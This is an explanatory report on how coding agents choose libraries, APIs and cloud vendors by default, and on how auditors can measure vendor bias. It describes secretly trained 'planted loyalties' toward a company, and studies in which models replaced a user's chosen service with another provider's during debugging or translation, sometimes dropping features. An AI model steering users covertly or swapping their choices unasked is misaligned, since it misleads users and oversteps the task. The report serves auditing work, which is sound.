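# Vendor bias in the libraries, APIs and cloud platforms that coding agents choose by default

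## What a coding agent chooses when nobody names a product

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps, using tools like a terminal. People often ask one to add a database or a way to take payments without saying whose product to use. The agent must then choose a vendor, meaning the company or project behind a product. The product it uses in such cases is its default choice.

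*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark study, asked 13 models for Python code that "publishes a batch of messages" through some third-party managed service. Amazon's models wrote code for Amazon's own queue service, AWS SQS, and all the others wrote code for Google Cloud Pub/Sub. The study had also documented suitable services from Confluent, Microsoft, IBM and Alibaba.

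The prompt's heading, "Pub/Sub Messaging", may explain part of this. "Pub/sub" is the usual abbreviation for publish/subscribe, a pattern in which one program posts messages and others collect them, but it is also nearly the name of Google's product, so the heading could have pushed models toward Google. It does not explain why Amazon's models, given the same heading, chose Amazon. Vendor bias is a systematic tilt like this, measured against a stated baseline, that the needs of the task do not explain.

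### The kinds of product, and what it costs to leave them

A library is code that a program imports and runs as part of itself. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) looked for library choices in the import lines of code files and in manifests, which are files such as `package.json` or `requirements.txt` that list the outside packages a project needs. An API is the set of calls through which one program uses another, often over a network. An SDK is a library that a vendor publishes to make its API easier to call. With a managed service, the vendor runs the software on its own machines and the customer uses it through the API. A cloud platform sells many managed services from one account, along with the processing, storage and networking they run on.

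An answer to the message request involves nearly all of these at once. The Google version imports the SDK `google-cloud-pubsub`, calls its publish function, reads a credential named `GOOGLE_APPLICATION_CREDENTIALS` and sends the messages to a managed service on Google's cloud platform. The Amazon version does the same job with the SDK `boto3` and a pair of AWS access keys. The choice of which SDK to import therefore also determines which cloud provider the customer will have an account with and pay.

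Lock-in is the difficulty of leaving a vendor once software depends on it, and it varies a good deal between these products. Most libraries are easy to replace by rewriting the calls and running the tests, although a framework that shapes a whole application is harder to remove. A managed service adds credentials, running costs and often stored data, and how hard it is to replace depends largely on whether its interface is proprietary. Confluent Cloud and IBM Event Streams, two of the documented options for the message task, both work with the client library `confluent-kafka` and the same calls, so most of the code should stay the same after a move between them. Moving from Google Cloud Pub/Sub to SQS requires rewriting the calls.

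Cloud platforms are the hardest to leave. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year. It attributed this to fees for moving data out (egress fees), differences in features and interfaces, and staff skills that do not carry over. It concluded that these barriers lock customers into their initial choice.

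According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft are removing egress fees for UK customers who switch, for at least 180 days. The regulator also expects coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of switching, "at least to a degree". Agents may therefore make a careless platform choice easier to undo, though the CMA added that the effect of the providers' measures on customer choice remains to be seen.

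### From request to commitment

An agent usually begins by reading the repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. In an established project, the existing code often determines which products the agent chooses. Ong points out in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* that Anthropic's instructions to Claude Code tell the model to use existing libraries and follow existing patterns, and name no preferred products. An empty project has no patterns to follow, and Ong argues that the model's choice then depends on what it absorbed in training.

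Real code changes support the difference between old and new projects. Twist and Zhang examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by five coding agents. While 29.5% of them imported a library, only 1.3% added a new dependency to the project, though nine pull requests in TypeScript and JavaScript added 95 between them. The sample covers public repositories with more than 100 stars, where choices such as the database have mostly been made already, so it probably understates how often agents make such choices in private projects and first prototypes. The results suggest that an auditor who tests only mature repositories will see few default choices.

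When the repository doesn't settle which product to use, the agent either recalls candidates or searches for them. Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) reports that Claude Code searched the web in about 30% of sessions, Cursor in two thirds and Codex in 94%. For newer kinds of product, such as sandboxes for running code, Claude Code's rate rose to about 80%. Searching does not necessarily add new candidates. Nine in ten of Codex's queries used operators such as `site:`, which restrict results to chosen domains, and a model that restricts a query to one vendor's website must already have recalled or found that vendor.

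At this point the agent may propose a product and wait for approval, or it may go ahead without asking, and this affects what it chooses. Armature found that agents told to implement a feature without asking anything tended to build it in-house. When a simulated user could approve proposals, agents chose market leaders and the cloud platforms' own services less often, and for file storage they sometimes chose Cloudflare R2 where they had previously always used Amazon S3.

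Next, the agent installs the package by adding it to the manifest and downloading it, unless it is already there. Codex runs in a cloud workspace that comes with client libraries for PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL. Ong suspects that such preinstalled software nudges the choice because it removes an installation step that could fail, but did not test this separately.

Then the agent writes configuration, including addresses, names of secret keys and deployment settings. The user often has to do part of the setup, such as opening an account and pasting in a key, and for many users this will be the first clear sign that they have a new supplier. Ong and Vikati (2026) write in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* that the tool Claude Code picks is the one that ships.

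Later files make it harder to switch vendors, because code for error handling, tests and monitoring will refer to the vendor's types and messages. The first choice can also carry over to unrelated functions. When Catal and colleagues had agents build whole repositories, later files for jobs that any vendor could have supplied, such as translation, often used the same vendor as the first file.

### Where a default can enter during training

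A preference for a vendor can enter at each stage of a model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of web pages, books and public code. A database product that appears in thousands of tutorials becomes a likely continuation of "add a database", whether or not it is the best one.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example requests paired with good answers written by people or other models. The model learns to imitate those answers, including their coding style and the products they use. If most of the file storage examples use Amazon S3, the model may learn to choose it by default.

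In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a test or a judging model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A coding agent attempts its tasks in an environment, a simulated workspace with its own software. If one vendor's product works in that workspace and its rival's cannot connect, attempts that use the first will score higher, even if nobody intended to favour it.

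After training, the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's request) can shift the choice again. Ong and Vikati say that Claude Code's picks reflect training data, tuning on human feedback and the system prompt, but they acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effect of a product's quality from that of its frequency in training text.

### Four explanations for the same line of code

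An import of Google's messaging SDK looks the same whatever led the coding agent to choose it. At least four explanations are possible, and they call for very different responses.

| Explanation | Do the needs of the task account for the choice? | Did someone intend the preference? | Is it disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible default | Yes | Not necessarily | There is nothing to disclose |
| Incidental bias | No | No | Usually not, because nobody decided on it |
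| Openly commercial default | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Planted loyalty | Not necessarily | Yes | No |

The transcripts published by Amplifying, the firm behind Ong and Vikati's study, include an example of a sensible default. In a new web project, a user wrote "i need a database, what should i use", and the model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose PostgreSQL, an open-source database. Its stated reasons were that PostgreSQL is reliable, scales well and is supported by every hosting provider. An auditor can check the claim about hosting support without relying on the model, and such support reduces lock-in because a user who is unhappy with one host can move the database to another.

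When a coding agent is asked for a script that turns speech into text, its choice of provider may reflect incidental bias. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how unevenly seven models spread their code across providers, using the Gini index, which is 0 when all providers get equal shares and approaches 1 when a single provider gets everything. Speech recognition was the most uneven task, with an average of 0.91. The task hardly requires such concentration, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Alibaba all sell speech recognition. The most likely cause is that public code contains far more examples for some providers than for others. The index alone cannot confirm this, because it would be the same if someone had created the preference deliberately.

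An openly commercial default is one that the seller announces. If a user of the app builder Lovable types "Add login to the app", the app needs somewhere to store the accounts. According to Lovable's documentation, its built-in backend is on by default, and the agent will enable it without asking unless the user changes a setting. Replit (2025) likewise announced that its new database was the default for all new apps on its platform. Announcing a default does not remove lock-in. Lovable's users cannot change the hosting region once the backend is running, and removing the backend deletes it permanently, so they have to export their data first. Users may still not know what they are using, either. Lovable's backend is built on open-source software from another company, Supabase, which says that everyone building with Lovable is already using Supabase, "whether or not they realize it".

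A planted loyalty is a preference that someone deliberately and covertly trained into a model to serve a particular party. Suppose an employee with access to the training data adds a few hundred tasks in which the agent, whenever the repository belongs to a bank, picks one company's message queue and defends the choice with plausible technical reasons. The company has paid for this, and no document mentions it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* similarly defines the wider phenomenon as someone intentionally causing a model to advance the interests of a specific actor, possibly a corporation, without the knowledge of operators, auditors and users. *Secretly loyal AIs* also requires that the model conceal the loyalty from detection. The first paper's definition is more useful for vendor choices, because there is little for the model to conceal when it merely picks a product.

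Intent is the difficult part of the definition. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. The behaviour was undisclosed and centred on one person, yet xAI said it was unintended and arose because the model knew who had made it. If that account is right, the behaviour belongs with the incidental cases. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates the content of a motivation from its origin for this reason. Tests of default choices measure content, meaning which vendor the agent chooses, how often and under what conditions. An auditor has to infer the origin from other evidence.

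Published rules somewhat narrow the possible explanations when a model favors its developer's products. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which says the company does not want Claude "to privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users", and OpenAI's Model Spec, which forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. A developer that has published such a rule cannot later present a hidden tilt toward its own products as an openly commercial default, so the tilt would have to be an accident or a breach of the rule.

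### Who bears the cost

A poor choice of product hurts users first, and those who know least about software are the most exposed. In one of Armature's test sessions, the simulated user, a hobbyist with a travel app, asked only that entries still be there when the app was reopened. Five minutes later Claude Code recommended the database service Neon, the user agreed, and the agent installed it. Neon may have been a good choice, but a person who did not know that the app needed a database could not compare suppliers, and would discover a poor choice only when the bill rose or the app outgrew the service.

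Rival vendors lose sales they may never hear about. In Ong and Vikati's tests, the responses mentioned AWS Amplify, Amazon's hosting product for web apps, 24 times and never recommended it. A lot of business is already at stake. Vercel, a hosting company that does well in these tests, said in April 2026 that coding agents started over 30% of the deployments on its platform. Some vendors may also lose sales to the model's own code. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, which repeated the tests with the newer Claude Fable, found that this model picks a vendor less often than its predecessors and writes the feature itself more often.

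Auditors most need to know whether a vendor preference was deliberate, but the easiest evidence to collect, counts of the products an agent picks, can't settle that. Catal and colleagues warn that their own results are not evidence of intent. An auditor who relies on counts alone may accuse a developer of planting a preference that came from the training text, or may overlook one that somebody paid for. Some of the largest counts also come from companies with a stake in the results. Armature sells growth services to makers of developer tools, and Amplifying runs private benchmarks for them. Both have published their underlying data, so an auditor can at least recount the picks before relying on them.

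## Deciding what counts as bias and how to measure it

Whether a coding agent is biased toward a vendor depends on how often it should choose that vendor. Suppose an agent answers 100 requests for a message queue, and five suitable vendors get 70, 15, 10, 5 and 0 of the answers. If every vendor should get an equal share, the leader is 50 percentage points over. If its share should match its market share of 32%, it is 38 points over. If models with no tie to any of the vendors choose it 55% of the time, it is 15 points over by that standard. If it is the best product for 80 of the 100 tasks, it is 10 points under.

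An auditor should therefore choose a baseline before running the test, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the one that gives the expected answer.

### Four baselines

Equal shares are a reasonable baseline when the products being tested are interchangeable. *BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) grouped APIs that do the same job, such as weather forecasting, into sets of five and used questions that every API in a set could answer. An unbiased model would choose each API a fifth of the time. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) went further by showing three models ten skincare products with the same price, rating and description, one under a real brand name and nine under invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, ten times its equal share.

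That preference was weaker than it looks. When Chu and Hou compared the real brand with one invented rival at a time, they estimated that the rival would win half the comparisons if its rating were 0.075 stars higher. A model that uses a familiar name only to break ties can produce the same counts as a model with a strong preference. Real message queues differ in price, limits and documentation, so a departure from equal shares may be partly justified. The baseline also depends on which vendors are listed. Adding five obscure ones to a list of five would halve the leader's expected share from 20% to 10%.

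A safer version of the idea is to change only the name. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, gave four models five product pages to rank and put an invented brand on one of them. Their criterion, "equal rank at equal content", doesn't require deciding what share a brand deserves. They also give a reason for favouring established brands, which is that these brands often have better quality control and more satisfied users. The reason is fairly strong for software, because a widely used database has more of its problems solved online and more people who can maintain it.

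Comparing models' picks with market shares takes popularity into account. *The Invisible Hand* did this for cloud hosting, using a report that gave Amazon 32% of the market and Microsoft 23%. Amazon's share of the generated code was above 30%, which looks close to its market share, but Microsoft's was 2%.

Such figures measure spending, however. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports each provider's share of the 168 billion dollars that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in one quarter. A bank that moved to Azure ten years ago counts for far more in these figures than a thousand new prototypes, where agents make most of their default choices. The shares also change. Amazon lost three points and Google gained three in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft's share was 20% in the second quarter, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off*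 (Haranas, 2026). Many open-source libraries have no sales. For these, *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) uses the growth in GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark, and acknowledges that this is an imperfect measure.

Control models, which have no known tie to any tested vendor, provide a third baseline. VIBENCH, Catal and colleagues' benchmark, uses DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast as controls. If Google's models choose Google products more often than these three do on the same tasks, popularity and good documentation cannot easily explain the difference, because they should affect the controls too.

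The same subtraction removes any tilt that the controls share. Large models are trained on much the same public code, so they could all over-use a vendor without any of them showing an excess. The controls also differ. On single requests they chose Google 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9% of the time, an average of 28.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google in 23.8% of its answers, more than 4 points below that average but almost 5 points above Grok. An auditor using only Grok as a control would have found a tilt toward Google, while Catal and colleagues, using all three, found a tilt away from it.

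Ties between companies also change. Microsoft and OpenAI amended their partnership while Catal and colleagues were doing their study, and Haranas reports that Anthropic and SpaceX have since entered the list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies. An auditor therefore has to recheck the controls' ties for each audit.

Comparing an agent's choice with the best option for the task comes closest to capturing what vendor bias means, but this baseline is the hardest to establish. The same problem arises in online marketplaces, where a platform may recommend its own products more often simply because they are cheaper or better, as Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023) point out in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*. One test estimates how prominent a product should be, given its price, quality and other attributes, and treats any extra prominence for the platform's own products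 as bias. On this test, Amazon's own-brand goods were 46% to 50% less visible in search than comparable rivals, although most consumers surveyed believed that Amazon favoured itself. The result depends on which attributes are included, because omitting a relevant one can produce a false finding of bias, while including one that past favouritism has inflated, such as sales rank, can hide actual bias.

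Another test compares how products perform after a platform recommends them. If the platform's own products do worse than rivals it recommended equally strongly, it recommended its own too strongly. For a coding agent, the measure of performance might be the monthly bill or the rate of failed deployments.

Twist and colleagues tried other proxies for best fit. They compared the libraries in models' answers with those in a reference solution for each task, and they asked for projects to which Python is poorly suited, such as a low-latency trading platform. They also compared the technologies each model used with those it recommended when asked for a ranking. A reference solution is only one of several good answers, and a model's ranking may have the same bias as its code. Even so, the ranking is easy to obtain, and if a model installs a product other than the one it recommends, its choice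 is wrong by its own ranking.

Control models are the best place to start for an auditor who suspects that a developer favours its own products. Best-fit tests can then focus on the kinds of product where the excess over the controls is largest.

### From picks to numbers

The simplest measure is whether an agent has a default. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) defines an agent's default as the option it chooses in more than half of its sessions in a repository with no relevant examples. By that rule, the vendor with 70 answers is the default, but there is no default when the answers split 45, 40 and 15.

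The Gini index measures how unequal the whole distribution is. *The Invisible Hand* computes it as

$$GI=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i}$$

where $n$ is the number of vendors and $x_i$ is the number of answers that use vendor $i$, with the vendors in order from least used to most used. In the example $n$ is 5 and the ordered counts are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 70. The factor $2i-n-1$ takes the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so the top of the fraction is 0 − 10 + 0 + 30 + 280 = 300. The bottom is 5 × 100 = 500, and the index is 0.60.

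*The Invisible Hand* gives the index's maximum as 1, but its formula cannot exceed $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.80 for five vendors. Values are therefore not directly comparable between product types with different numbers of vendors. The index also depends on which vendors are counted, and the study includes only those that at least one model used for that type of task. If no model had picked the fifth vendor, it would drop out and the index would fall to 0.50, even though the agent's picks had not changed.

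Total variation distance from equal shares, the measure that Blankenstein and colleagues use, is easier to interpret:

$$TV=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i-\frac{1}{K}\right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of interchangeable products, $P_i$ is the share of picks that go to product $i$, and the vertical bars mean absolute value. In the example, the differences from 0.20 are 0.50, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. They add up to 1.00, and half of that is 0.50, so half of the picks would have to move to other vendors to make the shares equal. An auditor can replace $1/K$ with each vendor's market share, or its share of control models' picks, to measure distance from those baselines instead.

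Models also tend to favour tools near the top of a list. To average this out, Blankenstein and colleagues ran each question five times and rotated the list so that every API came first once.

Neither the Gini index nor total variation would change if the 70 picks went to a different vendor. They show concentration, but not who benefits. The VIB estimator tests for one particular beneficiary, the vendor tied to the model's maker. For each scenario, meaning a kind of task such as messaging, VIBENCH computes

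$$\delta_{m,s,F}=\hat{p}^{\,a(m)}_{m,s,F}-\hat{p}^{\,a(m)}_{\mathrm{ctrl},s,F}$$

where $m$ is the model, $a(m)$ is the vendor tied to its maker, $s$ is the scenario and $F$ is the set of outputs under study, such as answers to single requests. The first $\hat{p}$ is the share of the model's outputs that use that vendor, and the second is the same share among the control models ("ctrl"). The final score is a weighted average over scenarios:

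$$VIB_m(F)=\sum_s w_{m,s,F}\,\delta_{m,s,F},\qquad w_{m,s,F}=\frac{n_{m,s,F}}{\sum_r n_{m,r,F}}$$

The weight $w$ is the number of outputs $n$ that the model produced in scenario $s$, divided by the number it produced across all scenarios $r$. If the leader in the example belongs to the model's maker, and message queues are the only scenario, the weight is 1 and VIB is 70 − 55 = 15 percentage points.

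Averaging can hide a narrow preference. In VIBENCH's single-request test, every model answers each of 20 scenarios 60 times, so each scenario counts for 5% of the average. Suppose a model always chose its maker's product in one scenario where the controls never did, and matched the controls in the other 19. It would score only 5 points. A deliberately planted preference could well be that narrow, so an auditor should read the scenario scores as well as the average.

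When the user's code already contains a vendor's service, the natural baseline is the user's own choice. *The Invisible Hand* measures departures from it with the modification ratio:

$$MR=\frac{N_m}{N}\times 100\%$$

$N$ is the number of cases in which the model received code that used a service, and $N_m$ is the number in which it replaced that service with another provider's. MR can't be calculated from the 100 answers above because their prompts contained no code. If the same agent then debugged 200 programs that each used a service, and replaced the service in six of them, its MR would be 3%.

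This ratio depends heavily on the choice of prompts. DeepSeek-V2.5 had an MR of 1.4% on the full set of prompts, but 38.6% on a smaller set that the researchers had deliberately selected for triggering replacements. The auditor should also record both the original service and its replacement, because not every replacement favours a vendor. Models sometimes swap a paid service for a free Python library.

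### Reading the vendor off the code

All these numbers depend on labelling each piece of code with the right vendor. Labelling relies mainly on imports, endpoints (the web addresses a program sends requests to) and environment variables (named settings, often keys, that a program reads from outside its code). For example, an import of `boto3`, an address containing `amazonaws.com` and a variable named `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` all point to Amazon.

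A single clue may not be enough to identify the vendor an agent chose. Confluent Cloud and IBM Event Streams share a client library, so an auditor may have to look for a variable such as `IBM_EVENT_STREAMS_APIKEY` to tell them apart.

When an output uses $k$ vendors, VIBENCH gives each a score of $1/k$, so a file that imports both `boto3` and `google-cloud-pubsub` counts as half Amazon and half Google. This rule is crude, because a file with twenty calls to Amazon and one to Google also counts as half Amazon and half Google. *The Invisible Hand* didn't need such a rule, because it searched only for services relevant to the task and found no code that used two of them.

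To check VIBENCH's labels, two of its authors independently labelled 400 outputs drawn at random from 60,845. They agreed on 373 (93.25%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled the 27 disagreements and used the settled labels to refine the automatic rules, which afterwards matched those labels in 397 cases (99.25%). Since they refined and tested the rules on the same 400 outputs, accuracy on new code is probably somewhat lower. A small error rate hardly affects a gap of 15 points, but some of VIBENCH's statistically significant gaps are under 3 points, and errors that fell mainly on one vendor could distort those.

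*The Invisible Hand* used a larger check. Two authors spent about 70 hours each reviewing 10,000 labels and reported no mistakes. But the program had already assigned those labels, and people are more likely to miss an error when they review an existing label than when they label the code from scratch.

### Repeated answers and clustered resampling

Researchers usually put each prompt to a model several times because its answers vary. Suppose the 100 answers in the example came from 20 prompts with five answers each. If the wording of one prompt suggests Google, all five answers may use Google, and the last four add little to the first. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating such answers as independent. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error, a measure of how far chance may have shifted the result, tripled once Miller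 accounted for the grouping.

A formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) cites in a discussion of language model tests, shows how much information the repeats cost:

$$DEFF=1+\rho(\bar{n}-1)$$

*DEFF* is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance (the square of the standard error). $\bar{n}$ is the average number of answers per prompt, and $\rho$ measures how alike the answers to one prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different prompts) to 1 (identical). With five answers per prompt and a $\rho$ of 0.8, the design effect is 4.2, so the 100 answers give about as much precision as 24 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for the leader's share widens from 61–79% to 52–88%. It now includes the controls' rate of 55%, so the 15-point excess could be chance even if that rate is exact.

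Clustered resampling accounts for this without an estimate of $\rho$. A program draws 20 prompts at random from the original 20, with replacement, so some can come up more than once and others not at all. It keeps all five answers to each drawn prompt together, recalculates the measure, and repeats this thousands of times. The range covering the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

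VIBENCH resamples whole prompts 10,000 times and recalculates the controls' rate each time. For agents that write whole repositories, it keeps all the files from one run together. Monaco and colleagues also resample whole prompts. *The Invisible Hand* put each code generation prompt to the models 20 times but resamples single responses, so its significance tests probably overstate how certain the results are. Large differences may remain after this is corrected. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling whole groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider but did not change the ranking of the models.

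The right group for estimating uncertainty may be larger than a prompt. VIBENCH has 12 single-request prompts about batch speech-to-text, and a model that chooses Google for one of them will probably choose it for others. Grouping by scenario would be safer for a claim about coding in general, but there are only 20 scenarios. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual corrections tend to understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups. VIBENCH's intervals are therefore more trustworthy for its own 20 scenarios than for coding tasks in general.

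Extra repeats cannot make up for a shortage of prompts. In Miller's worked example, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against getting steadier answers by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model that normally picks a vendor 60% of the time might then pick it every time, which is not what users see. An auditor who can collect 1,000 answers will usually learn more from 200 prompts asked five times each than from 10 prompts asked 100 times each.

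## Testing single requests for libraries, languages and cloud services

The simplest test of vendor bias is to give a model one request that names no product, record which product its code uses, and repeat this many times in fresh sessions. The model has no repository to read, no web search and no preinstalled packages, so its choice mostly reflects its training and the wording of the prompt. The test is also cheap. *The Invisible Hand* covered seven models for a little over $5,000.

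That study tested cloud services and other providers, while Twist and colleagues tested libraries and programming languages. All the models in both studies came out in 2024 or earlier, so an auditor should not use their scores to rank current models.

### Which providers the models chose

*The Invisible Hand* covers 30 scenarios, such as payment processing and speech recognition, each with at least five suitable services. A program combined the scenarios with 145 specific requirements and six kinds of coding task to produce 17,014 prompts. The models returned 591,083 answers that contained code. Only the 20,026 answers to prompts without existing code show default choices.

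In those answers the median Gini index was 0.80, where 0 would mean equal shares. The models differed little, with averages from 0.77 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.82 for DeepSeek-V2.5. The kind of task mattered more:

| Scenario | Average Gini index | Most-used provider |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 0.91 | Google, in over 78% of answers |
| Translation | 0.88 | Google, in over 89% |
| Weather data | 0.84 | OpenWeather, in over 72% |
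| File storage | 0.69 | None above 50% |
| Authentication | 0.66 | None above 50% |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had suitable services in 15 of the scenarios. For most models, Amazon was the top choice in more of these scenarios than Google was, but five of the seven models used Google in a larger share of their answers. The favourite can therefore depend on whether an auditor counts scenarios or answers. Microsoft did badly on both measures and appeared in only 2.0% to 8.6% of each model's answers.

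Some of these figures depend on doubtful labels. For marketing email, 80.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 19.7% of Llama-3.1's used a provider that the study calls "SMTP Inc." SMTP is the standard protocol for sending email, and nearly every mail provider supports it. GPT-4o's code probably just used the protocol. If so, its high Gini index of 0.85 reflects a choice that doesn't tie the user to any company. Llama's index of 0.55 looks much fairer, although more of its answers committed the user to a particular company.

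The Google label has a similar problem. In one answer printed in the study, the code calls Google through `speech_recognition` and `googletrans`, two open-source libraries, and contains no account key. The prompts for new code asked for "open-source services", which would favour libraries like these. Such code sends the user's data to Google but doesn't require a Google Cloud contract. An auditor should count it separately from code that needs a contract, because only the contract brings the costs of lock-in.

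### Replacing a service the user had already chosen

The study began by chance when one of its authors was writing a voice control program for smart home devices. The program used Dragonfly, an open-source framework that could use speech recognition software the author's organisation already had, and it failed because a few lines were missing. Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash, asked to debug it, rewrote it to use Google Speech Recognition, which the study describes as a paid service. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same prompt, added the missing lines.

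To find out how common this was, the researchers had GPT-4o write programs that each used a particular service. They asked the seven models to debug the programs, translate them from Python into Java, add unit tests, add a feature or remove dead code (code that does nothing useful). The models replaced the original service with another provider's in 11,582 of 571,057 answers, or 2.0%. Claude-3.5-Sonnet had the highest rate, 3.9%, and DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama-3.1 had the lowest, 1.4%. Most replacements happened in translation and debugging, where models often restructure the whole program. The rate was 0.3% when the task was to add tests or a feature.

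At a rate of 2%, a developer would see about one replacement in every 50 requests. A casual user could miss it, but an agent that edits code all day would soon make one.

Replacements most often went to Google (14.9%), followed by Apache (6.9%), while Amazon received 2.1%. The providers that received replacements showed no significant correlation with those that models chose for new code, so replacements do not simply reflect the models' default choices. The move to Java explains part of the pattern, since Apache and the Spring framework, both well established in Java, received almost as many replacements as Google in translation tasks.

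Microsoft had the largest share of replaced services, at 11.5%, but that share depends on how many of the test programs used Microsoft, so the replacement rate for each provider is more informative. Models replaced Vercel in 16.0% of the cases that used it, and they replaced Nuance, which the study lists as Dragonfly's provider, in 9.7%. They never replaced Twilio or MongoDB, although each appeared in more than 4,000 cases.

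Some replacements removed features the program already had. When asked to add live translation to a customer service bot that used Microsoft's Azure to speak its replies, GPT-3.5-Turbo returned a short program that translated text with Google Cloud but no longer produced speech. Other replacements are easier to defend. When asked to remove a useless loop from an image compression program, GPT-4o also removed a Google Cloud service. That service had only supplied a quality setting, while an ordinary Python image library did the compression.

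The researchers then tested whether people would catch such changes. They showed altered answers to 50 people with at least two years of research or development experience and asked whether each answer followed the prompt and was acceptable. Participants accepted the altered code in 87% of the votes. The researchers concluded that 87% of participants could not directly notice the replacement. That conclusion is too strong, because some people may have noticed the new service and not minded. The test also had no unaltered answers for comparison.

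The results were clearer in the second half of the experiment, when the researchers pointed out the replacement in the original Gemini case. 66% of participants called it unnecessary, and 60% said it undermined their right to choose. Many developers would therefore object to such a change if they noticed it, but might well approve it in an ordinary review. An auditor can use a program to compare the imports and endpoints before and after each edit instead of relying on reviewers to notice changes.

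### Libraries and programming languages

Twist and colleagues gave eight models 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems with reference solutions, and collected three answers to each. They paid particular attention to NumPy, a free library for numerical work. The reference solution did not use NumPy in 305 of the tasks, but at least one of the eight models used it in 192 of those. Individual models used it in between 76 and 165 of the 305.

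The prompt had told the models to use at least one external library, which could have inflated the result. The researchers therefore repeated the test on two models with the instruction softened or removed, and the same few libraries still dominated. There was a clear difference only when the prompt told the models to use Python's standard library unless something else was strictly necessary. Even then, the external libraries they did import came from the same group.

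The models were just as conservative when they started new projects. Each wrote the first code for a web server 100 times, and 88% of the answers used Flask, a framework from 2010. FastAPI, which was released in 2018 and was gaining GitHub stars much faster, appeared in 9%. Claude-3.5-Sonnet was the exception, using FastAPI in 48% of its answers and Flask in 39%. For database projects, every model used the library SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its answers.

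For programming languages, the researchers chose five projects that they considered a poor fit for Python, including a low-latency trading platform and a web server for many simultaneous requests. Python programs usually run more slowly than programs in compiled languages such as C++ and Rust. The researchers tested eight models on each project, and Python was the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. The study's headline figure of 58% is this share of combinations, not a share of answers. No model used Rust for any of the projects.

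The models often recommended better languages than they used. Asked to list the best languages for the trading platform, GPT-4o-mini put C++ first and Python fifth, then wrote the platform in Python all 100 times. A model's top recommendation was also the language it used most in only seven of the 40 combinations.

*The Invisible Hand* found a similar gap between the service providers that models say they prefer and the ones they use in code. Models ranked the available providers for each scenario, and these rankings had a significant positive correlation with the models' actual use of providers in only 8.1% of cases. Asking a model which providers it prefers is therefore a poor way to find out which ones it will use. Across the 30 scenarios, GPT-3.5-Turbo had 18 different favourites when it ranked providers but only 11 when it wrote code.

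Twist and colleagues also tested three prompts that told two models to think about the choice of language before writing code. The models then used their top-ranked language most often in 23 of 30 combinations. When told to list the best languages first, GPT-4o-mini went from using Python for every trading platform to using C++ for every one. This suggests that its advice and its code differ because it has the relevant knowledge but does not apply it when it goes straight to code.

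### Whether newer models behave differently

Many current models reason before they answer, so their choices may contradict their own advice less often. Less direct evidence from newer models suggests that strong defaults remain.

*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* tested five recent models as agents on problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. When the required language was unfamiliar, the agents often avoided it at first by writing a prototype in Python. This shows that they still fall back on Python, but not how often they would choose it for a finished product, since each problem specified the language.

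Google's dominance of the message-queue answers that Catal and colleagues collected is a more recent example of concentration in cloud services.

Models can also make the same choice when no option is better than another. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time. That word is far from the most common in English, so a default does not have to be the most frequent option in the training text. Agreement between models from different companies also does not show that their shared choice is the best one.

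A current model could choose different tools from the models of 2024. For example, it may now choose FastAPI more often than Flask. An auditor can reuse the old prompts but needs to collect new answers.

### When the popular choice is the right one

One objection to all these results is that popular products are often good choices, both because they are easier to maintain and because the model may be better at using them. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five models 3,011 programming problems in each of nine languages. The models succeeded significantly more often in mainstream languages than in niche ones, where their code frequently failed to compile. If a user has no preference, a product or language that the model can use correctly is usually the better choice.

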